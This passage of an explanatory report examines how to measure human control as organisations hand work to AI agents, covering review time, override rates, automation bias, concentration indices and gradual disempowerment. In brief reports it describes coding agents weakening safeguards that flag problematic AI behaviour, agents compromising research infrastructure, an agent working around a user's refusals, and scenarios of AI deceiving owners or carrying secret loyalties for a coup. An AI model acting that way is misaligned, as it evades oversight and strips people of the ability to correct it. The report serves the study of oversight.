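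An agent that adds a goal of its own raises a further problem. Chockler and Halpern discuss a case in which one person drops a lit cigarette near a forest and, just as the fire is dying, another deliberately pours oil on it. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré hold that only the second person caused the forest fire. Chockler and Halpern think the first person also caused it, with a responsibility of 1/2, if the second would not otherwise have started a fire. Applying Hart and Honoré's view to a chain of agents would require deciding whether an AI system can act deliberately in their sense.

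The changed-wishes test avoids that question. An evaluator can vary the seller's first instruction, let the agents work as usual and record what the last one does. Testing the whole chain also matters because, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, control requires the goals of the parts to fit both the overall goal and one another. Ten agents might each follow their instructions closely and still get in one another's way, for example if one lowers the price to attract buyers while another rejects every offer below the original price.

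## Human control inside organisations that automate

When a company or public body hands work to AI agents, it may become more powerful while the people who run it lose track of what it does. Its external power is its ability to affect the world, such as by raising prices across a market. Its internal control is how far the people inside it decide what it does. (Accountants use "internal control" more narrowly, for procedures that prevent fraud and error.) The two can combine in four ways.

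| | People inside decide what it does | People inside mostly don't |
|---|---|---|
| Much external power | The Bank of England, where a committee of nine votes on the interest rate | Knight Capital, a trading firm, for 45 minutes in August 2012 |
| Little external power | A housing co-operative whose 20 members vote on every repair | An online shop whose AI agent picks the stock and prices while the owner checks only the bank balance |

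Knight handled about a tenth of US share trading. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight failed to install new code on one of its eight servers, and that server began sending unintended orders. Staff had the authority to stop it but couldn't find the cause. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made the problem worse, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The software was ordinary, and Knight's staff lost control of it without any AI system gaining control.

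*Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. The home insurer's board may still choose which regions to serve after its staff have lost control of individual claims. A measure of internal control therefore needs a separate entry for each level of decision and each group of people. Board votes and shareholdings determine who may give orders, but they don't show whether anybody can tell how the agents carry them out.

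### Indicators of internal control

| Indicator | How to collect it | How an organisation could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of consequential decisions that people make | Sample decisions and trace who chose between real alternatives | Count signatures as decisions, or reclassify automated decisions as minor |
| Time available per review | Divide reviewers' working hours by their caseload, and log how long each case stays open | Leave cases open on the screen |
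| Override rate, and what follows an override | Compare the system's recommendations with the final decisions, then follow the overruled cases for months | Set reviewers a quota, which they meet by overruling trivial cases |
| Ability to operate with the AI off | Switch it off without warning and record how much work gets done | Hold the drill on a quiet day, or switch to another AI system |
| Smallest number of people whose refusal would stop an action | Map who has to take part, then test what happens when they decline | List approvers whom managers can replace or bypass the same day |

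The share of decisions that people make depends heavily on how an analyst counts. Suppose the insurer's AI agents settle 9,900 claims of $500 each, and its staff settle 100 claims of $100,000 each. People make 1 per cent of the decisions but control 67 per cent of the money. Neither figure includes the decision about what counts as storm damage, which affects thousands of claims and may not appear in any log. An outsider should draw up a list of consequential decisions before the insurer automates, so that managers can't later leave out the ones they hand over to the agents.

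### From doing the work to supervising it

Armstrong and Shah's team studied this shift inside companies by interviewing executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT Sloan. At the hospital network Mass General Brigham, doctors and nurses tried out a tool that drafted replies to patients' messages for them to edit. An insurer that the report calls Epsilon wanted its field assessors to review information assembled by an AI tool instead of searching the manuals themselves. Some of the new supervisory jobs require skilled troubleshooting, while others consist of tedious checking.

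People at these companies still decided what to automate. At another insurer, Lambda, the AI team received more than 300 proposals in 2023 and chose about 30. But interviews about early projects can't show how often a doctor's edits changed what a patient was told.

OpenAI has published more detailed figures about its own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents completed research tasks without human help.

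| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided, March | Completed unaided, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't mean that agents did 46 per cent of OpenAI's research. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign, so part of the rise may not reflect better agents. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. Watching a training run for problems is a form of supervision, so researchers are delegating some of their oversight as well as their work. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

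OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each human workday in mid-August, so people accounted for 24 per cent of the working time. But the company maintains that people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, which fits this account but can't show how far the agents' analyses shaped people's choices.

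### Time for each review

Suppose one reviewer at the insurer has to approve 400 automated decisions in an eight-hour day. If the reviewer takes no breaks, each decision gets 72 seconds. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the reviewer can complete only 48, or 12 per cent, and has no time for the rest.

One response is to show people fewer cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Microsoft's view that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. If the insurer's system flags 40 difficult claims and the reviewer spends ten minutes on each, 13 seconds remain for each of the other 360. That is a better use of the reviewer's time, but the flagging rule determines what the reviewer notices, and errors the system makes confidently will stay among the 360 unflagged claims. Using a few of the ten-minute checks on a random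 sample of those claims would show how much the rule misses.

Changes in review time can be more informative than the average review time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agents' work becomes more complex. It also suggests tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

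Supervising several agents at once leaves even less time for each. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10 per cent of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, manage three or more agents simultaneously at some point each week.

The time reviewers have limits how much attention they can give, but they may give less. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described prompting an agent and approving its actions while focusing only on whether the final result worked. Some noticed only later that they had been checking less, and no single behaviour consistently distinguished effective from ineffective oversight. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents can overwhelm their reviewers long before any particular failure gets through, so a good safety record gives little reassurance that oversight is working.

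### What an override rate of 1 per cent means

If the insurer's reviewer overrules 4 of the 400 decisions, the override rate is 1 per cent. This shows that the reviewer can overrule the system, but not whether they do it well, because very different situations produce the same rate.

| Situation | System's errors | Errors the reviewer corrects | Correct decisions the reviewer overturns | Wrong decisions at the end |
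|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewer | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewer | 40 | 4 | 0 | 36 |
| Good system, confused reviewer | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

An auditor can tell the top two rows apart by carefully rechecking 50 of the 396 decisions that the reviewer approved. On average, the auditor would find between four and five errors in the second situation and none in the first. Another way to test the reviewer is to plant known errors among the cases. Mitchell and colleagues recommend treating the ones the reviewer misses as a signal for a break, a change of task or retraining.

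A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. The system may have improved, perhaps by learning from earlier overrides, or the reviewers may have given up. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Managers who respond by rewarding overrides will get more of them, whether or not they are justified. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that recording reviewers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use against the people it was meant to support.

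An override also has to stay in effect. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent then continued in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set.

People can work around restrictions too. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Computing power for training them fell by 59 per cent in the following week, but increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. This doesn't mean the restriction failed, since it applied only to Astra, but it did little to slow the company's training overall. An evaluator should report how many overrides are still in force after, say, 90 days, and how often the organisation reached the same result another way.

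### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one of the clearest experiments, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard diagnostic categories after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

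| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns overstates the harm, since correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the first column above what the radiologists would have achieved unaided. The suggestions were also simulated, and were wrong far more often than those of a product a hospital would keep using.

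Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did measure unaided performance in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 physicians questions about skin conditions, then showed them an AI system's answers with sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent over 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

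In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 8 of the 23 cases where they thought a cited source supported the AI, and in 23 of the 25 where they saw no such support. The numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted themselves may have been more inclined to see support in a source. Still, recording their own answer first, a safeguard that Mitchell and colleagues recommend, did not stop physicians from giving up correct answers.

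Measures of internal control should use the cases in which the AI is wrong, because only those show whether people can resist it. Rates across all cases can look much more reassuring. In a trial of an AI tool for pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found harm from adopting wrong AI advice in only 0.2 per cent of observations, but that percentage includes all the observations in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Chanda and colleagues' physicians gave up a right answer in only 3 per cent of all decisions, but in 35 per cent of the cases where the AI contradicted a right answer. Patients have more reason to care about overall accuracy, which improved.

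### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. An official then reviewed the highest-scoring applications without being told why they had scored so high. The administration also demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, which left many owing tens of thousands of euros. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the government resigned in January 2021, a month after a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice").

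An official examined each high-scoring application, so an audit that counted human decisions would have found nothing wrong. Asking what those officials knew and following up internal objections would have revealed more. In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the administration, concluded in a memo that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo.

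However, the affair is weak evidence that AI took control from people. Officials and politicians chose the all-or-nothing approach to repayment, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until 2019. The model influenced which parents were scrutinised, but people decided how harshly to treat them. The tax administration had great power over these families throughout, and its formal human review did little to protect them.

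### Working without the AI

An organisation that can't function without its AI has little real power to switch it off. At the pace its staff worked before automation, the home insurer would need 5,000 people to serve its half of the market. It employs 300, who could do about 6 per cent of the work if the agents stopped. The board can still order a shutdown, but that would leave most customers waiting, so it will tolerate a lot of problems with the agents before doing so.

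Even 6 per cent may be optimistic, because people forget how to do work they only watch. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a system does, the less prepared its operators are to take over when it fails. A drill should therefore use current staff, run long enough for a backlog to build up, and record which urgent cases the staff handle correctly. If the insurer can switch to another company's AI during the drill, it is protected against its supplier but still depends on AI.

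Stopping work is easier than doing it without AI. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The pause showed that people there could halt an important activity, but didn't show whether they could carry on without agents. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median researcher would have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the agents.

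### Whose refusal would stop an action

The refusal measure is the smallest number of people who could stop an action by declining to take part. Suppose the insurer's chief executive wants to raise premiums for elderly customers who are unlikely to switch. She needs a compliance officer to sign the plan, either of two pricing managers to change the rates, and at least 60 of 100 clerks to handle the letters. The measure is 1, because the compliance officer could stop the plan alone. Without the compliance officer's refusal, stopping it would take both pricing managers or any 41 clerks.

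Once agents set the rates and send the letters, the chief executive needs only the compliance officer to cooperate. The measure is still 1, because one refusal can stop the plan, but two of the three ways to stop it are gone. If the chief executive can replace the officer or waive the signature, no number of refusals can stop the plan. An evaluator should therefore list every separate group that could block the action, leaving out the person who ordered it. A refusal should count only if the action stays blocked for a stated period, such as 30 days, while managers look for somebody more willing.

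More vetoes are not always better. If each of the 100 clerks could block any change in premiums, the insurer could become almost unable to act. Coleman found this problem in the Security Council.

### Why leaders have needed willing staff

Leaders who depend on many people have to avoid giving orders that those people would refuse, delay or leak. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google decided not to renew it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, but it couldn't run the company without its staff. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week.

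Both companies relied on specialists whom rivals were eager to hire, which gave them more leverage than most employees have. Employees can also limit managers without open revolt, because a manager who expects objections may never propose the plan. Some of the strongest examples come from governments, which have needed soldiers and officials to obey them.

Automation can weaken this limit even if nobody loses a job. Armstrong and Shah describe companies that use AI to predict what their in-house experts would say, based on documents those experts have already produced. The investment firm MFS explored using this to draft client proposals. The team still edits the draft, but an expert who isn't consulted can't object to a promise the firm shouldn't make. At OpenAI, fewer researchers now attend the sessions where other teams help them fix their experiments, and one team has stopped holding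 them. This saves time, but fewer colleagues see an experiment early enough to question it.

A few employees may gain leverage instead. If three engineers maintain all the insurer's agents, they could halt more of its work than the claims handlers ever could. An AI agent might also refuse an improper order, though the developer that trained it would then largely decide which orders count as improper.

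### Tighter control from the top

Staff discretion to refuse bad orders also allows them to ignore good ones. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1967 that leaders lose some control at every level of a hierarchy. If five levels each preserve 90 per cent of what leaders intend, only 59 per cent reaches the customer, whereas a single layer of automated agents might preserve 95 per cent. Automation would also remove claims handlers who are careless or favour their friends.

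Research on public administration offers some support for this view. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis describe how computers took over routine decisions about Dutch student grants and traffic fines. Officials who had judged individual cases lost most of their discretion, and much of it passed to the people who designed the systems. A minister who understands the design can then apply a policy identically everywhere, but without that understanding may depend on the designers more than ministers used to depend on the officials.

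Automation may therefore tighten or weaken leaders' control, and in both cases other employees decide less. Surveys of employees can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can the refusal measure, because fewer people can block an order in both. Distinguishing them requires evidence of what happens when leaders try to change something.

| Test | If leaders' control has tightened | If leaders have lost control too |
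|---|---|---|
| Change an instruction in randomly chosen regions | Customers' treatment changes as intended | It barely changes, or changes only in the reports leaders see |
| Plant errors in the reports that leaders use | Leaders or their auditors catch them | The errors carry through into decisions |
| Have leaders choose an option that the agents didn't propose | They can specify it and check the result | They can't judge whether it is feasible or whether the agents did it |

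For example, the insurer's board could tell the agents in 20 of its 40 regions to pay storm claims under $1,000 without an inspection. Comparing the two sets of regions would show how closely the agents follow the board. Ideally, the insurer would have run the same test on its human claims handlers before automating, as a comparison. The auditors should get the results from customers and bank records, because the agents compile the board's own figures.

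## Telling concentration among people from transfer to AI

Concentration is a shift of influence from many people to few, for example from an insurer's claims handlers to the board that directs the AI agents replacing them. Transfer is a shift of influence from people to AI systems that no person effectively directs. Either may happen when a firm automates, and an AI system's large effect on a market doesn't show which one has. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that AI can change who has power over whom without acting independently, for example through surveillance that works as its operators intend.

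Two numbers can distinguish concentration among people from transfer to AI. The human share is the fraction of influence over an outcome that an analyst credits to people rather than AI systems. It falls when influence transfers to AI. The effective number of people describes how evenly the human share is spread among people, and it falls when influence becomes more concentrated.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

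The usual starting point for measuring concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of squared shares:

$$HHI=\sum_i q_i^2$$

Here $q_i$ is person $i$'s fraction of all the influence that people hold, so the fractions add up to 1. Abe's concentration score for voting bodies has the same form. Competition authorities apply the index to firms' market shares, usually expressed as percentages. In the example from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent of a market score 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600 points, or 0.26 if the shares are expressed as fractions. The department generally treats a market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated.

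The inverse, $1/HHI$, is easier to interpret. For the four firms it is 1/0.26, or about 3.8, so the market is as concentrated as one with 3.8 equal firms. The department's threshold of 1,800 points corresponds to 5.6 equal firms. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical book about such measures, interprets the inverse more concretely, as the average number of times someone must draw two units of market share at random to get two that belong to the same firm.

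Abeltino and colleagues warn that the index measures direct shares and leaves out indirect ties, so an analyst should trace control to its ultimate holders before squaring the shares.

### A hundred people and one AI system

Suppose a hundred people each hold 0.5 per cent of the influence over a town's economy, and an AI system holds the other 50 per cent. Whether influence has become concentrated among people or passed to AI depends on who, if anyone, directs the system.

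| Who directs the AI system | Human share | Effective number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 100 |
| One of the hundred | 100% | 3.9 |
| A board of five, equally | 100% | 17 |
| All hundred, equally | 100% | 100 |

If nobody directs the system, each person has 1 per cent of the human share. The index is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, and its inverse is 100. If one person fully directs the system, that person has 50.5 per cent and the other 99 have 0.5 per cent each. The index is then 0.505² + 99 × 0.005² = 0.2575, and its inverse is about 3.9.

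An observer could watch the same system make the same decisions in all four cases. The figures differ only because the analyst credits those decisions to different people. Asking the townspeople about their own influence wouldn't help much, since 99 of them each have 0.5 per cent whether one neighbour directs the system or nobody does.

Using one index for everybody, with the AI system as the 101st holder, would hide whether anyone directs the system. The effective number of holders is 4.0 if nobody does and 3.9 if one person does.

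The choice of index also matters. *Entropy and Diversity* describes a family of effective numbers that differ in how much weight they give to small holders. When one person directs the AI system, the family includes these values:

| Effective number | Value | What it emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| Count of people with any influence | 100 | Every holder equally, however small |
| Based on entropy | 19.4 | Holders in proportion to their shares |
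| Inverse of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 3.9 | Large holders |
| Inverse of the largest share | 2.0 | Only the largest holder |

The director could truthfully say that a hundred people have influence, while a critic could put the number at two. The book recommends plotting the whole family of indices, because researchers might otherwise choose the one that suits their conclusion. If there is room for only one number, the inverse of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is a reasonable choice, provided the largest single share appears beside it.

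### Splitting entropy into two parts

Shannon entropy makes it possible to say how much of a change in the overall distribution comes from transfer and how much from concentration. For shares $p_i$, it is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Imagine drawing a unit of influence at random and trying to find out who holds it. Entropy is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions this takes on average. An efficient questioner could first ask whether the holder is a person or an AI system, and then which one. If $s$ is the human share, the total splits in the same way:

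$$H=H(s,1-s)+s\,H_{\text{people}}+(1-s)\,H_{\text{AI}}$$

The split is exact because logarithms turn products into sums. If people hold a share $s$ of the whole, someone with a fraction $q_i$ of that share has $s q_i$ of the whole, and $\log(s q_i)=\log s+\log q_i$. The $\log s$ terms go into the part between people and AI, and the $\log q_i$ terms go into the part among people.

The next table compares the town before it had an AI system, when each person held 1 per cent, with two of the later possibilities.

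| Situation | Between people and AI | Among people, times $s$ | Among AI systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI system | 0 | 6.64 bits | 0 | 6.64 bits |
| Nobody directs the system | 1 bit | 3.32 bits | 0 | 4.32 bits |
| One person directs it | 0 | 4.28 bits | 0 | 4.28 bits |

The total falls by about 2.3 bits if nobody directs the system and by about 2.4 if one person does. In the first case, $H_{\text{people}}$ is still 6.64 bits, so people are as equal as before and the whole fall comes from the lower human share. In the second, the human share is still 100 per cent and the whole fall comes from inequality among people.

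According to *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019), the exponential of entropy is the only standard effective number that separates into independent parts within and between groups, unlike the inverse of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If nobody directs the AI system, the overall entropy-based effective number is $2^{4.32}=20$, which is 2 between the groups multiplied by an average of 10 within them.

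Two features of the split can mislead. The part between people and AI is 0.47 bits whether people hold 90 per cent of the influence or 10 per cent, so the analyst must also report the human share. The part among AI systems depends on how the analyst counts them. If nobody directs a system, treating it as a thousand equal copies would add about 5 bits to the total, although nothing in the town had changed. The human share and the effective number of people avoid this problem because neither depends on the number of AI systems.

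### Partial credit

Most real cases probably fall between full direction and none. Suppose that when the director's wishes change, the system's decisions follow 40 per cent of the time and otherwise stay at a default that nobody chose. Crediting the director with 40 per cent of the system's influence adds 20 percentage points to her own 0.5.

- The human share is 50 + 20 = 70 per cent.
- The director has 20.5/70, or about 29 per cent, of the human share. Each of the others has 0.5/70, or about 0.7 per cent.
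- The index is 0.293² + 99 × 0.00714² = 0.091, so the effective number of people is about 11.

Influence has therefore both transferred and concentrated. The more credit the director gets, the less transfer the figures show and the more concentration. Measured concentration changes faster, however. Crediting her with only a tenth of the system's influence raises the human share from 50 to 55 per cent but reduces the effective number of people from 100 to 55, so a small error in attribution can make a fairly equal town look unequal.

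Researchers have tried to calculate partial credit from information theory. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the human share of an outcome $Z$ as the fraction of its entropy that remains once everything the automation does is known:

$$\text{Resp}(Z)=\frac{H(Z\mid\text{automation})}{H(Z)}$$

The person's share is 0 if the automation's output lets an observer predict the outcome perfectly, and 1 if it doesn't help predict the outcome at all. Douer and Meyer apply this to weapons that identify targets but leave the final decision to an operator. They find that the operator's share is still often low, because a sensible operator usually follows a system that is better at the task. Douer then tested the model with people aided by classification systems of varying quality. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective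 Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer, 2019) concludes that people's share is small when a system far exceeds their abilities, even if they formally have a major role.

Different rules can give the same supervision very different amounts of credit. Suppose the town's AI system recommends approving half of all applications, and its director overrules one recommendation in ten, reversing approvals and refusals equally often. Counting the decisions she changes gives her 10 per cent of the credit. Douer and Meyer's formula gives her 47 per cent, because even occasional overrules make the result much harder to predict from the system's recommendation. The effective number of people is 55 under the first rule and about 9 under the formula.

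Douer and Meyer's formula also measures a person's unique causal contribution rather than their influence. A director who ignored the system and tossed a coin would score 1, though the results would have nothing to do with what she wanted. She would score 0 if the system had learned her standards perfectly, even if it would adapt as soon as she changed them. Douer and Meyer also assume that the person and the system behave stably over time. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds measures for a single past event, including one of how reasonable the person's action was. These can help an accident investigator, but the changed-wishes test is a better basis for measuring the human share of influence.

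### When people lose share but gain ability

A fall in the human share doesn't always mean that people can do less. Bales argues that power-over has a dual nature, meaning that whenever one party gains it, another loses it, but that power-to does not. If an AI system comes to dominate people, those people lose power. But a researcher who cures cancer may gain wealth and the ability to do more, while patients also gain years in which to pursue their own goals. Strictly, only illegitimate power-over has this dual nature, so the basketball coach's power over players does not count.

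This distinction undermines a simple argument for expecting AI to disempower people, which is that AI systems will gain power and one party's gain is another's loss. People usually expect AI systems to seek power because money and technology help with almost any goal. That reason concerns power-to, whereas the claim that one party's gain is another's loss is true of power-over. The conclusion doesn't follow unless something connects the two kinds of power.

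Bales thinks people might lose power as AI systems gain power-to, because the systems could take limited resources or use their new abilities to dominate people. A system that seizes a mine, for example, leaves the mine's owner with less metal, while a better mining technique can leave everyone with more. Whether people lose therefore depends on how AI systems acquire and use their power-to, which is an empirical question.

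Shares of influence must add up to 100 per cent, so one party's share can grow only if another's shrinks. Suppose the undirected AI system gains half the influence on the town's economy, while the number of goals each of the hundred townspeople can reliably attain rises from eight to sixteen. The human share of influence falls from 100 to 50 per cent, but each person's individual power rises from 3 bits to 4.

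Shares can also fail to show a loss that everyone suffers equally, as with the voting indices that sum to 1. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* explains how several parties could lose control together. It cites a 2025 finding that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so a failure at one of them could affect many companies at once. Insurers, their customers and their regulators might all be less able to act, with no gain to anyone.

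An analyst should therefore publish a measure of ability, such as average individual power, next to the two numbers. If the human share falls while ability rises, people have suffered relative disempowerment but are not less able to run their own lives.

### Observations that separate the two cases

Ownership records and job titles identify the nominal holder, the person who is supposed to direct an AI system. Checking whether that person actually directs it requires observing what happens when something changes.

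| Change | If the holder directs the system | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| The holder changes their mind | Outcomes change to match | Outcomes stay the same or soon drift back |
| Someone with different aims replaces the holder | Outcomes move towards the new holder's aims | The old pattern continues |
| Engineers install a different model with the same instructions | Outcomes barely change | Outcomes may change a great deal |
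| The holder gives no instructions for a month | New policy questions wait, or the holder can reopen them later | The system settles them for good |

No single row is conclusive. A new chief executive might keep the old policy because competitors leave no alternative, and two models might behave alike because their developers trained them on similar data. Changing the person and the model separately gives better evidence. For instance, the home insurer could run four versions of its claims system in comparable regions and record the percentage of storm claims each pays.

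| | Director asks for generous terms | Director asks for strict terms |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% |
| Model B | 76% | 46% |

Changing the director's request moves the result by 30 percentage points, while changing the model moves it by 4. This is good evidence that the director controls how generous the insurer is, so any influence the claims handlers have lost over that question has mostly gone to her. If these effects were reversed, transfer to AI would be more likely.

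Even then, if the model's developer could readily change how the model behaves, influence has concentrated in another company. It has transferred to AI only to the extent that nobody at either company can steer the result.

The director's share of the influence in such an experiment depends on how we calculate it. She accounts for 30 of the 34 points of movement, or 88 per cent. Statisticians often compare variances instead, which means squaring the differences, and by that measure her share is 900/916, or 98 per cent. The raw differences, 30 points and 4, are more informative than either percentage.

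Governments and large firms will seldom agree to experiments like this, but some useful changes happen without them. In 2005, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of those deaths had little to do with the economy. They found that growth often changed afterwards, particularly in autocracies. Researchers could similarly study the sudden departure of executives who direct AI systems. Model updates also help because they happen on known dates. If an insurer's refusals jump on the day its supplier releases a new version, and nobody at the insurer has changed an instruction, the board probably didn't decide on the increase.

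### Where the method breaks down

Influence has no common unit across different parts of life. Suppose people hold 90 per cent of the influence over a country's laws and 10 per cent over its financial trading. The overall human share is 50 per cent if laws and trading count equally, and 70 per cent if laws count three times as much. Bales avoids calling power "zero-sum" partly because that would require a common measure in which gains and losses could add up to zero, and an overall human share needs a common measure too.

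A similar problem can arise within a single activity. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much a person's input reduces the information a model needs to specify an AI-written text. If the model would need 200 bits without the input and 120 bits with it, the human contribution is 80/200, or 40 per cent. The measure ranked pairs of texts in the same order as human judges about 96 per cent of the time, although the test used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. But supplying a summary earned different scores for different kinds of writing. News articles in the data were about four times as long as the abstracts of academic papers, while the summaries were of similar length. The measure also doesn't reflect importance. An official who tells an AI system to write a letter refusing a permit supplies little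 of the letter's information but makes the decision that matters to the applicant.

Pooling different areas can hide concentration as well. Suppose an AI system runs each of five towns, and a different person directs each system. The effective number of people across all five towns is 5, but each resident lives under a system directed by one person. The analyst should calculate both numbers for each town and each kind of decision, and combine the results only with weights that readers can see and change.

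The effective number also treats holders as independent. Van Dam shows how much this can matter, using data on American industries. The effective number of industries, based on how evenly workers were spread among them, rose from about 10 in 1850 to about 80 in 1960. But after an adjustment for industries that employed people in the same occupations, diversity had fallen steadily since 1900. Similarly, a hundred officials who all follow the same AI adviser count as a hundred holders, even though one change to the adviser could change all their decisions.

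Testing people one at a time also gives misleading results when they share control of an AI system. Suppose two people can each redirect the town's system alone. An analyst who tests them separately will credit each with the system's entire 50 per cent, which brings the town's total to 150 per cent. Dividing the credit equally between them gives a human share of 100 per cent and an effective number of 7.5. Now suppose the system changes course only when both agree, and both are initially content with its present course. Changing one person's mind then does nothing, so the analyst credits neither and finds a transfer to AI, even though the pair has complete control. An analyst should test a board or committee as a whole first, and then divide its influence among the members using a measure of voting power.

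The hardest case is an AI system that shapes what its director wants. Experimenters who assign her wishes at random can show that the system obeys her, but the random assignment also removes any influence the system normally has over those wishes. To detect that influence, they would need a separate comparison, for example between directors briefed by the system and directors briefed by human staff. If only the first group's aims gradually move towards the system's defaults, some of the influence credited to the directors should be credited to the system.

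## Which loss is more likely, and whether the difference matters

No country has yet automated most of its work, so nobody can observe whether influence ends up with a few people or with AI systems that nobody directs. Forecasts differ mainly on whether the owners and rulers who gain from automation could keep their gains.

### Whether the powerful would keep control

Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument accept that most people may lose influence as AI replaces their labour, but doubt that everyone will. A company run by AI agents still has shareholders, who receive its profits and can dismiss its managers. They therefore ask for a plausible story in which no shareholder, taxpayer or corrupt politician becomes richer and better able to get what they want.

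Many such stories rely on AI systems that deceive their owners or tamper with the figures their owners see. The critics regard that as plain misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers and users didn't intend. If people can keep AI systems fairly honest, deny them property rights and avoid a world war, the critics expect any influence that most people lose to go to other people. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* describes the result as a loss of power more than of income, because most people would lose their bargaining position at the same time as the political system lost its reason to represent them.

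*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the powerful would not be safe either. Decision-makers at every level would face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resisted would eventually be replaced by those who didn't.

Suppose two companies start out the same size. One lets AI agents decide almost everything and grows by 20 per cent a year. The other's owners make the main decisions themselves, which slows its growth to 10 per cent. After 20 years, the cautious company is nearly seven times its original size, but its share of the pair's business has fallen from 50 to 15 per cent. Both sets of owners have grown richer, as the critics predict, but the cautious owners control only that 15 per cent, and the other owners have little say over the rest.

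This reply depends on competition, since a monopolist or a dictator with no serious rival can decide slowly at little risk. It also depends on how hard it is to take decisions back. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which boards overrule their AI systems and the share price collapses because the systems had the better strategy. Such a board still has influence if it can accept the loss and carry on, but very little if shareholders would replace it within a week.

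According to the same profile, the first leaders who adopt AI will gain power and lose control only later. The two camps therefore make similar predictions about the early years, and evidence that power is concentrating today doesn't count against a later transfer to AI. Concentration seems more likely to come first, since it requires only that AI systems do what their owners tell them.

### How a small group could take power

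Seizing a country has usually required help from many people, including soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could remove that obstacle.

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. A president who sends robots to clear a square doesn't need an officer to agree.
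- Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty. An army might deploy them in the belief that it controlled them, when in fact they would obey one person at the critical moment.
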